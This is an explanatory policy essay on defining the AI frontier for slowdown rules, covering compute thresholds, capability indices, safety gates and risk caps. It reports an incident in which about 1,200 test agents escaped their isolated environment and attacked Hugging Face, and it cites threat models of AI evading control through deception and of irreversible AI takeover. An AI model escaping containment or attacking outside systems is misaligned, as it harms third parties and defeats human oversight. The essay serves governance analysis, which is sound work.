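# Defining the AI frontier for a slowdown rule that binds the leaders and lets others catch up

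## Why a slowdown rule needs a definition of the frontier

A slowdown rule is a binding limit on how fast AI developers may improve their systems' capabilities. The best-known proposals of 2026 target the few companies that build the most advanced systems. People in the field call both these systems and these companies "the frontier." A government that orders the frontier to slow down must be able to determine whether the order binds a given company.

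Nobody has settled on a definition of the frontier that would bind the leaders and let others catch up. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists definitions based on capability relative to the best existing models, on capability combined with danger, and on the computing power used to build a model. Counts of frontier companies differ too. In September 2026 David Sacks, who chairs the US President's council of science and technology advisers, wrote in a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI hold a duopoly at the frontier. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed three frontier companies in a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*. When employees of "frontier AI companies" signed a public statement in July 2026, the signatories came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Thinking Machines, a much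 smaller firm. The same slowdown order would therefore bind two companies on the narrowest of these readings and at least five on the widest.

### How the question became live in 2026

The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) gave the debate the term "pacing", which means deliberately slowing progress at the frontier without stopping it. The first version had 1,171 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a later copy has 1,386. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then move faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They argued that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down alone.

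The workers asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that deliberate pacing would require. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down yet. One policy advocate who had talked to many of them told her that they did not want a pause.

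That same month something had gone wrong at OpenAI. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *AI Pacing Agreements*, gives the outline: during a test of hacking ability, about 1,200 AI agents escaped the isolated environment in which they were running, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave this incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay he published on September 12. The other was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which in his view had sped up progress drastically since the summer. He proposed three steps:

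1. Each frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, independent outside assessors with access close to that of employees, who check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where antitrust law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, China above all, so far as anyone can verify compliance.

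Anthropic acted on embedded evaluators immediately and on its own. Amodei wanted the government involved in the other steps, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes him asking for regulation that targets "all US frontier AI companies". His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, sets out five principles for legislation. Companies would assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and when they release it. Government or licensed testers would examine models and could block them. Embedded evaluators would become a legal requirement. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement by making companies wait before they use a much stronger new model to build the next one. The authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model whose safety and security had not kept up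 with its capabilities.

The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes all five principles as applying to companies "at or near the frontier". A legislator would have to turn that phrase into a test, but the principles need different tests. Placing an evaluator inside a company requires a list of companies. A safety standard that applies above some level of ability requires a measurement of each model. The waiting period applies to a model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones, so it requires a comparison between models.

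A slowdown is different from a stop. "Pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", Amodei wrote in September, and in November he called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". By contrast, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellect and pause advanced development until federal rules exist, Common Dreams reports. The distinction is a little blurry in practice, since the AI Futures Project includes a temporary pause among its pacing options, as a stopgap. But it affects how to define the frontier. A pause that covers everyone leaves the ranking of companies roughly unchanged, while a slowdown that covers only the leaders lets the others keep moving, so a list of frontier companies that was right in January may be wrong by December.

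### Terms the debate takes for granted

Training produces a model by having computers adjust a very large set of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on its training material. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Both use computing power, or compute. The amount used is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it.

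The training compute figure that comes up most often in US policy is 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred million billion billion operations. A chip that performed a million billion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, and 100,000 such chips would need a little under twelve days with no loss of efficiency. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*.

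Two developers who use the same amount of compute do not necessarily end up with equally good models. Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, and it rises as researchers find better methods. A developer can also save compute through distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a stronger "teacher" by training on its outputs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates the technique with DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and describes distillation as a cheap way for models to gain more powerful capabilities. Because the teacher must already exist, distillation cannot by itself push the state of the art forward. It helps followers, meaning developers whose best model is measurably behind the leader's, far more than it helps leaders.

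It is also only one of the ways followers benefit from being behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* instead uses the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider close behind another faces less wind. A follower can copy efficiency gains that the leader has already proved, buy the same specialised training data later and for less, or read what the leader's researchers publish.

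Open-weight models are those whose developers publish the weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify them. Closed models stay on servers run by the developer or its partners, and customers use them as a service. In late 2025 the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. Open-weight models complicate a slowdown rule because the rule can bind the developer, but the developer cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

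### Three decisions inside any slowdown rule

Whoever drafts a slowdown rule has to decide which developers or models it covers, what the covered companies must do more slowly, and when the legal test for coverage changes.

A slowdown rule can define the frontier by model or by company. A rule that covers a particular training run or product may leave the same company's other work alone, while one that covers companies applies to everything they do, including research on models they never release. A domestic rule does not control developers in other countries, as the AI Futures Project notes of its own proposals, so a US rule leaves Chinese followers unrestricted wherever it draws the line.

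*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of pacing for the covered companies. Input limits reduce the resources, mainly compute, used to improve AI. Safety gates hold a developer at a given point until it meets a standard. Speed limits cap progress over a given period. The AI Futures Project has put tentative numbers on some of these. In one option, companies would spend at least 70 percent of their compute on inference for outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for improving capabilities. In another, the only models companies could use for AI research would be those that finished training at least nine months earlier.

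With these numbers, it matters a great deal which companies the rule covers. Suppose a covered leader has 100 units of compute and an uncovered follower has 10. Under the allocation rule, the leader may spend 5 units on improving its models. If the follower splits its compute evenly between customers and research, it also spends 5. The AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety research would advance capabilities by about as much again, which would bring the leader to the equivalent of 10, though its rivals could read the same research. The leader's tenfold advantage in compute therefore shrinks to twofold or disappears, only because the rule doesn't cover the follower. If it did, the follower could spend only half a unit on improving its models.

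The last decision is when the line should move, which is easy to overlook when a bill is new. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that frontier training compute doubles roughly every six months, while the legal thresholds written in FLOP stay fixed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a compute threshold that rises over time, so that it only ever affects a small number of systems. Drafters could instead let a regulator reset the figure, or tie it to whatever the leader has built. They also need to decide what happens when a follower catches up, and when a former leader falls behind and wants to be released from the rule.

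### Two ways to get the line wrong

A definition of the frontier is over-inclusive when it covers developers the rule was not meant to bind, and under-inclusive when it misses developers the rule was meant to bind.

A threshold fixed at 10^26 FLOP can become over-inclusive as training runs grow. If the largest runs passed that figure in 2025 and the six-month doubling continues, the largest runs two years later will use about sixteen times as much compute. The rule will then slow down a company whose biggest run is a sixteenth the size of the leader's, even though that company is a follower, at least on compute.

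*Beyond Training* (2026) observes that existing compute thresholds count only the compute used for training, not inference, and concludes that they miss a whole class of highly capable deployments. A developer can train a model with compute just below the threshold, then let it reason at length about each problem or run thousands of copies of it together. The resulting system may do things that a single copy of a larger model, answering quickly, cannot. The developer still falls outside the rule because its training compute hasn't changed.

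A definition that covers too many developers burdens firms for little gain in safety, and it may protect the leaders from competition. A definition that misses even one developer at the frontier can defeat the rule, because that developer can keep advancing at full speed while its rivals wait. Changing the definition to reduce one of these errors will usually increase the other.

### Why leave followers free at all

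One reason to bind only the leaders is that followers pose less risk today. Amodei, making a different point, wrote that the Hugging Face incident did minimal economic damage, but that a more capable swarm of agents, just as badly aligned with human intentions, could have caused a catastrophe. If harm grows with capability, a weaker model with the same faults can do less harm, and a rule that holds back weaker developers adds little safety for the burden it imposes. But a model that trails by several months can still arrive before the world is ready for it. Leicht worries that defenders against cyberattacks may still be reeling from one leader's powerful hacking model when an open version of it appears.

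The other reason is that if everyone slows down together, the gaps between companies stay as they are, and the leaders keep their position without having to defend it. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, predicts that under an industry-wide freeze "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate the market share". He puts his institute's own model about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, makes a similar complaint about any blanket slowdown that companies coordinate privately. Both men have an obvious interest in the matter, but the mechanism they describe does not depend on their motives. They object to a slowdown that binds everyone, so a rule that binds only the leaders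 would address much of their objection.

The argument from risk rests on what followers' models can do now, so it would justify a line even if no follower ever caught up. The argument from competition needs followers to use their freedom to close at least some of the gap. As they close it, the argument from risk weakens, because a follower that reaches the leader's present level is as dangerous as the leader is now. A legislator who cares mainly about risk will therefore want a line at some level of danger, wherever the leader is, while one who cares mainly about competition will want a line that moves with the leader.

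### Four ways to draw the line

A legislator cannot simply write "dangerous" or "leading" into a statute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), this is partly why regulation more often uses thresholds based on compute, revenue or spending.

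A rule can cover any developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of compute. It can cover developers whose models reach a set level of measured capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) finds that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use this approach. A rule can also cover companies above a certain size, usually measured by revenue or spending on AI. Or it can cover every developer whose best model is within a set distance of the current leader's, so the line moves whenever the leader does.

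## Drawing the line by training compute

The main advantage of a compute line is that a regulator can apply it before training begins, whereas nobody can measure a model's abilities until later. A developer can estimate training compute in advance from the model's design and the amount of training data. It has good reason to get the estimate right, because a frontier run ties up tens of thousands of chips.

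*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for this kind of line, partly on practical grounds. Compute is a single number that a developer can calculate easily. It is hard to game, because using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model, whereas a developer can lower a model's score on a particular test without giving up much ability. Companies that rent out chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model design. More compute also costs more money, and Heim and Koessler estimate the chip cost at about $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP run and about $7 million for a 10^25 run, so a high line leaves out universities and most start-ups.

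A government that doubts a developer's own figure can check it against physical evidence. Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes in *The Closing Window* that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. He suggests using satellite images, supply-chain records and analysis of power infrastructure to look for chips that have been moved elsewhere. The research group Epoch AI already uses permits and similar data to track the compute and power use of large data centres, according to its *Epoch impact report 2025*. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that even states with little trust in each other might agree to limit the size of training runs, which is simpler than requiring developers to prove each system safe.

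A compute threshold is useful only if compute is related to ability. Researchers in many areas of AI have found scaling laws, which GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* describes as predictable improvements in a model's performance on its training objective as compute increases. Meta provided something close to a natural experiment in 2024, when it released eight text-only Llama 3 models of very different sizes within eight months. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* uses them to estimate how benchmark scores rise with compute. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, scored on that trend or slightly above it. But Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, because compute correlates imperfectly with performance in training, which correlates imperfectly with ability, which correlates imperfectly with risk.

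### Working out the size of a run

To get a model's training compute, multiply the number of chips by the operations each can perform per second, by the share of that speed the run actually achieves (its utilisation), and by the length of the run in seconds. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 of them for 90 days at 35 percent utilisation:

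100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP

The run passes 10^26 operations after about 33 days. Reaching only 10^25 in the same 90 days would take about 3,700 chips, and reaching 10^27 would take about 370,000.

Leaked data suggests that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. An A100 performs up to 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second, so at 35 percent utilisation the run would have used a little over 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

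Inspectors can count chips and days from outside much more easily than they can observe utilisation. The 100,000-chip run comes to 1.9 × 10^26 operations at 25 percent utilisation and 3.9 × 10^26 at 50 percent. So an outsider can tell that a developer could have passed a line, but usually needs the developer's or the cloud provider's records to tell that it did. Because the count is a total, a developer who uses half the chips for twice as long reaches the same number.

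### Where 10^26 and 10^25 come from

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced into US policy a threshold of 10^26 operations used in training, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers could still train models above these thresholds, but they had to tell the government about their training runs, report how they protected the models' weights from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

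The general line was meant for future models, and as of July 2024 no developer had officially reported one that crossed it, according to Heim and Koessler. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have crossed it is xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. President Trump had revoked the order by then, but the number stayed in use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* called 10^26 a standard for additional scrutiny, and several US laws and bills now combine it with a revenue test.

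The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines the frontier by capability and uses a compute threshold, ten times lower, to assign the burden of proof. The Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". One way for a model to fall into this class is to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since that is hard to establish, the Act presumes it for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. But it can rebut the presumption by showing that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute, and the Commission can designate other models on grounds such as their number of users.

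A rebuttable presumption works better for duties like notification, which burden a developer little while it argues its case, than for a limit on training. A developer cannot test a model it has not yet trained, so it would have to rebut the presumption with evidence from smaller models and forecasts.

### A cap that rises on a schedule

A legislature could turn a compute line into a slowdown rule by banning training runs above the line and raising it over time. Most published proposals with a hard limit aim for a halt, and their limits vary widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which would make training above a set figure illegal. Those four figures range from 10^24 to 10^27. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls its version a "Compute Pause Button".

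A rising cap would leave room for progress. Suppose the cap starts at 10^27 FLOP, the size of the leader's biggest run, and doubles each year, rising a little each day. Without the rule, the leader's runs would grow about fivefold a year, the rate that Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives for frontier training. A follower's runs start at a tenth the size of the leader's and also grow fivefold a year.

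| Largest training run (FLOP) | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader without the rule | 10^27 | 5 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^28 | 1.25 × 10^29 |
| Leader under the cap | 10^27 | 2 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^27 | 8 × 10^27 |
| Follower | 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 8 × 10^27 |

The cap binds the leader from the first day and the follower only after about two and a half years, when the follower's growth brings it up to the cap. From then on, both train at the same size. A smaller developer that started at 10^25 would reach the cap after about five years. No official has to draw up a list of companies, and a government cannot easily use the rule against a company it dislikes, an advantage that the AI Futures Project sees in compute-based slowdowns generally. The timeline assumes that the follower keeps growing, which would be expensive. At Heim and Koessler's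 prices, a run of 8 × 10^27 would cost about $5.6 billion.

The schedule also settles in advance which conditions should decide when to relax a limit, a question that *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes as unclear. But the cap then rises whether or not safety research has kept pace.

A cap on run size doesn't reduce the number of chips the leader has, and the leader will use them for other work. In August 2026 OpenAI moved its Astra model into higher-security environments after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. The chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the following week, but other models took up about 85 percent of the freed chips, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. A capped leader could similarly put spare chips into experiments and a larger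 number of smaller runs. The AI Futures Project's allocation rule would limit this by letting a company spend only a small share of its compute on improving its models.

### The same ability for less compute

Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho estimates that the requirement falls about tenfold a year, counting all stages of training. He gives 80 percent odds that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold, and warns that his best guess might change from one day to the next. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three lower estimates, of roughly threefold to fourfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches its higher figure by tracking the model that attained each level of ability with the least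 compute.

If an ability requires a run of 10^26 FLOP today, Ho's central estimate implies that a developer can reach it with 10^25 in a year and 10^24 in two. On the assumptions of the earlier calculation, the run would take about 37,000 chips for 90 days now, 3,700 next year and 370 the year after. If efficiency only doubles each year, the run still needs 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP after two years. If efficiency rises fiftyfold each year, it needs only 4 × 10^22 by then, which is roughly what four H100s could do in a year. So a line fixed at 10^26 might keep covering the models it was meant for over several years, or it might miss nearly all new models of that kind within one.

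The drafters of a slowdown rule therefore have to lower the line as methods improve if they want it to mark a level of danger, but raise it as the leaders' runs grow if they want it to bind only the leaders. Barnett argues for lowering it, and thinks that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. The cap in the table above rises, so followers get a larger compute allowance, and better methods also let them get more out of each operation.

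Efficiency gains also weaken the cap's effect on the leader. Researchers multiply training compute by the gain in efficiency to get "effective compute". Without the rule, the leader's effective compute grows fiftyfold a year, fivefold from bigger runs and tenfold from better methods. Under a cap that doubles annually, it still grows twentyfold. ChinaTalk points out that each step up in capability takes a multiplication of compute, so the fair comparison is between the logarithms of these two numbers. On that scale, the capped leader keeps about 77 percent of its former speed. Even if the cap never rose, the leader would keep about 59 percent, provided that better methods kept arriving at the same rate.

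Developers far below the line might gain less from better methods than the headline rates suggest, because the biggest gains may appear only in big runs. Ho describes experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older one called the LSTM. At 10^15 FLOP the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result, and at 3 × 10^16 it needed 26 times less. If this pattern holds, a cap on run size would also slow the improvement of methods. Ho does not regard this as settled, since the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the researchers extrapolated to 10^23. However, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) checked how many past innovations researchers could have developed under various compute limits, and concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically.

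### Compute that the count leaves out

A rule also has to specify which operations to count. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a paper by people at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Large-scale pretraining also suited regulators because it consumes scarce resources that they can track (Caputo 2025). Heim and Koessler advised them to count only pretraining, since later adjustments to a model usually added only about 1 percent more compute. That advice was reasonable in 2024 but is now outdated.

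Developers now put far more compute into reinforcement learning after pretraining. The model attempts many problems, and the training process strengthens whatever led to good answers. Epoch AI believes OpenAI built o1-high on top of GPT-4o, with additional training that probably took less than a tenth of the compute used for pretraining. Together with more time to reason about each answer, this training raised the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 48 to 77 percent, and on the hardest level of a mathematics test from 50 to 95 percent. Epoch AI estimates that the scores would barely have moved if OpenAI had spent the same compute on more pretraining.

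A regulator can count this stage too, as the EU does by adding up compute across all activities that enhance a model before its release. But a simple sum counts every operation equally. An operation spent on reinforcement learning may currently add much more ability than one spent on pretraining, so a model can stay under the line and still outperform models above it.

Distillation causes a different difficulty, because much of the relevant compute was used to train another model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the teacher's compute budget. Counting only the student's run leaves out the teacher's, and if a competitor trained the teacher, the student's developer may not know how large that run was. A cap on run size adds to the advantage that distillation already gives followers, because a leader would first have to train a teacher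 under the cap, while a follower can learn from the leader's model and stay far below it.

The training compute count also leaves out inference and the tools that a developer connects to a finished model, as Anthropic did when it turned Claude into the programming assistant Claude Code. Barnett thinks monitoring large clusters could partly make up for the omission of inference. If dangerous abilities turn out to require a lot of inference compute, only large clusters can supply it, and a government that enforces a training cap would already be monitoring those clusters.

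### Smaller runs, better models

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5 and outperformed it on useful tasks such as coding and search. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that, with new reasoning techniques, a developer could cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training using these techniques matches an earlier one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but it was under pressure from competitors and lacked the time and data.

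Heim and Koessler thought post-training improvements were unlikely to let a model skip generations of compute scaling. GPT-5 is close to a counterexample, but not quite one, because they had in mind models with many times more compute.

Under a slowdown rule, a mismatch of this kind binds the wrong company. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more, but did not clearly beat its rivals' best models on benchmarks. A line at three times GPT-4's compute, or roughly 7 × 10^25 FLOP by the earlier calculation, would have covered Behemoth but not o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

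Chinese developers used even less compute. A commenter on the forum post *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, both from 2025, each used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in pretraining, 100 to 200 times less than GPT-4.5. Reinforcement learning on an earlier DeepSeek model used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining, according to Epoch AI. Adding that much would still leave both models below the EU's line of 10^25 FLOP.

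OpenAI's own figures from late 2026 point to the same shift. They give each model's log-perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as the much older GPT-4.5. He thinks OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. The scores measure the result of pretraining, so they are only indirect evidence of how much compute it used.

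They also suggest that this period is over. Pretraining has improved again since GPT-5.3, with a large jump by GPT-6.2. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that OpenAI would return to larger runs, because post-training compute was growing about tenfold every four months and would soon make up a large part of the total. If the period is over, total training compute, including post-training, may again be a fair guide to which developers are at the frontier, at least among those that do not depend on someone else's model.

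### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these criticisms but say they never meant compute to be the final test. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says that legislators use the thresholds because these can easily, "albeit imperfectly", identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes them as a trigger for closer scrutiny, such as reporting and evaluations. Amodei's June 2026 proposal has this structure. According to ypyl's summary, *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), models above a compute threshold would undergo mandatory outside testing for dangerous abilities, and the government could block the release of those that failed.

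This is a good answer for a reporting law but a weaker one for a training cap, because the cap has no later stage at which a regulator could correct the first filter's mistakes. Heim and Koessler themselves hold that the cruder the measure, the lighter and less final the obligations that depend on it should be, and a ban on larger runs is about as heavy and final as an obligation gets. They allow an exception when the threshold is so high that it affects only a few well-resourced companies. A cap at the size of the largest existing run would meet that condition, but a cap at 10^25 would not.

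*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, but it states a preference for limits based on what the trained system can do. It also provides for tests of models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so that officials can see whether methods are improving and adjust the thresholds.

Such tests come after training, which Barnett argues is too late for the most dangerous systems. The weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, ordinary training already leaves copies on many machines, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy has been deleted.

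## Drawing the line by measured capability

Compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for danger. A regulator who tests capability directly doesn't have to rely on compute, or lower the threshold each time researchers find a way to get the same capability from less compute.

Equally able models also get equal treatment under a capability line. They may not under a compute line, Maldonado points out in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, because one developer may distil its model with little compute while another trains a similar one from scratch. A fixed compute line could also come to cover too many models. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities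 and update it regularly.

In 2024, California legislators tried to combine compute and capability in a bill, SB 1047. The May draft covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, as well as any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to match a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024 on common benchmarks. The second clause, which could only add models to the law's coverage, was meant to keep the law up to date as methods improved, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI. After critics objected that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced that clause with a minimum training cost of $100 million, which could only reduce the number of models covered. The governor vetoed the bill.

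### Danger levels and general scores

A capability line can mark either a specific dangerous ability or a score on a general index.

President Biden's 2023 executive order took the first approach in the definition that accompanied its compute threshold. It covered models that were very good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to be. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. The outside tests in Anthropic's June 2026 framework would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the other risks, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, focuses on automated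 AI research. It proposes thresholds for when that research is likely to pose severe risks, and incentives for companies that cross one to move resources into safer work.

The best-known general score is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI builds it with item response theory, a statistical method that examiners also use to compare students who sat different papers. The method assigns each model a number for capability, and each benchmark a number for difficulty and another for steepness, which is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. These numbers predict the model's score on the benchmark:

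expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−steepness × (capability − difficulty)))

The index assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. The index can compare models tested on different benchmarks, such as one from 2023 and one from 2026, provided that enough other models link those benchmarks.

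Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1. Models with capabilities of 140, 150, 160, 170 and 180 should score about 50, 73, 88, 95 and 98 percent. Moving from 140 to 150 on the index adds 23 percentage points to the benchmark score, while moving from 170 to 180 adds only 3.

A general index shows how fast the leader is improving and how far behind a follower is, so it is also useful for definitions that compare models with the best existing one. But it is less closely tied to harm. A specialised biology model could help someone design a pathogen and still score badly on an index made up largely of mathematics, coding and general reasoning. The AI Futures Project suggests focusing such an index on risky abilities, above all automating AI research. It also considers a ban on using models for AI research if they score above a set limit, but thinks a single country could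 hold that limit constant only if it were fairly high.

### Gates and their triggers

A safety gate is the slowdown rule that fits a danger level most naturally. A developer tests a model at intervals during training. If the model reaches the danger level, the developer must stop improving it until outside testers agree that the safeguards are good enough, for example that thieves could not easily steal the weights. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei's fifth principle, which covers models whose safeguards lag behind their capabilities, works this way, with set capability limits as the trigger.

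A capability gate needs someone with the power to enforce it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) contrasts two proposals published eight days apart. OpenAI's would not let the evaluator block a model's deployment, while Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse it. Anthropic's recent delay suggests what waiting at a gate might involve. The company moved pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve its alignment and the protection of its weights, and InfoCom reports that more than 100 additional employees will join that kind of work. But no regulator ordered the delay, and Amodei denied that a safety incident had caused it.

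Whether a gate lets followers catch up depends on how quickly they get through it. Suppose a leader reaches the gate eight months before a follower and needs six months to satisfy the testers. When the leader moves on, the follower is two months from the gate. If the follower also needs six months, it gets through eight months after the leader, and the original gap returns. If it can copy the leader's safeguards and get through in one month, the gap shrinks to three months. A gate therefore helps followers more if leaders have to publish their safety methods.

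Under Amodei's plan, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Anthropic plans to try 14 days. Common Dreams reports that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI called the proposed periods "too fast". A waiting period is easier to enforce than a gate because it ends on a known date, but it ends on that date even if the safety work is unfinished.

The AI Futures Project proposes a milestone called Automated Coder as the trigger for aggressive pacing. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up using AI. The group's members put the median arrival date between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about how much good aggressive pacing would do today, but they are confident that it should start by roughly the time Automated Coder arrives.

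Automated Coder is weak as a legal test because it depends on a choice that no company would actually have to make. A regulator would have to infer what a company would choose from staffing, experiments with and without AI, and engineers' reports. The group worries that by the time everyone agrees on the answer, AI may have passed more dangerous milestones. That is a reason to set the legal trigger somewhat below the level that causes alarm.

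### A cap on risk

Legislators could also regulate risk directly. The main advantage, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, is that such a rule could exempt a highly capable model that is demonstrably safe. The main drawback is that risk is even harder to measure than capability.

The AI Futures Project thinks a cap on assessed risk is probably the best system if a government can run it competently. The government would appoint several outside assessors with the same access as employees. They would estimate the chance that each company's operations over some future period lead to catastrophe. The regulator would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require the result to stay below the cap. The assessors have to estimate risk in advance because there is no second attempt after an irreversible failure.

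The group illustrates this with admittedly uncertain numbers. It supposes that at full speed AI would take 18 months to go from Automated Coder to outperforming top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It also supposes that regulation could reduce that chance to around 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. With three frontier companies, that gives a cap of roughly 1 percent per company per month.

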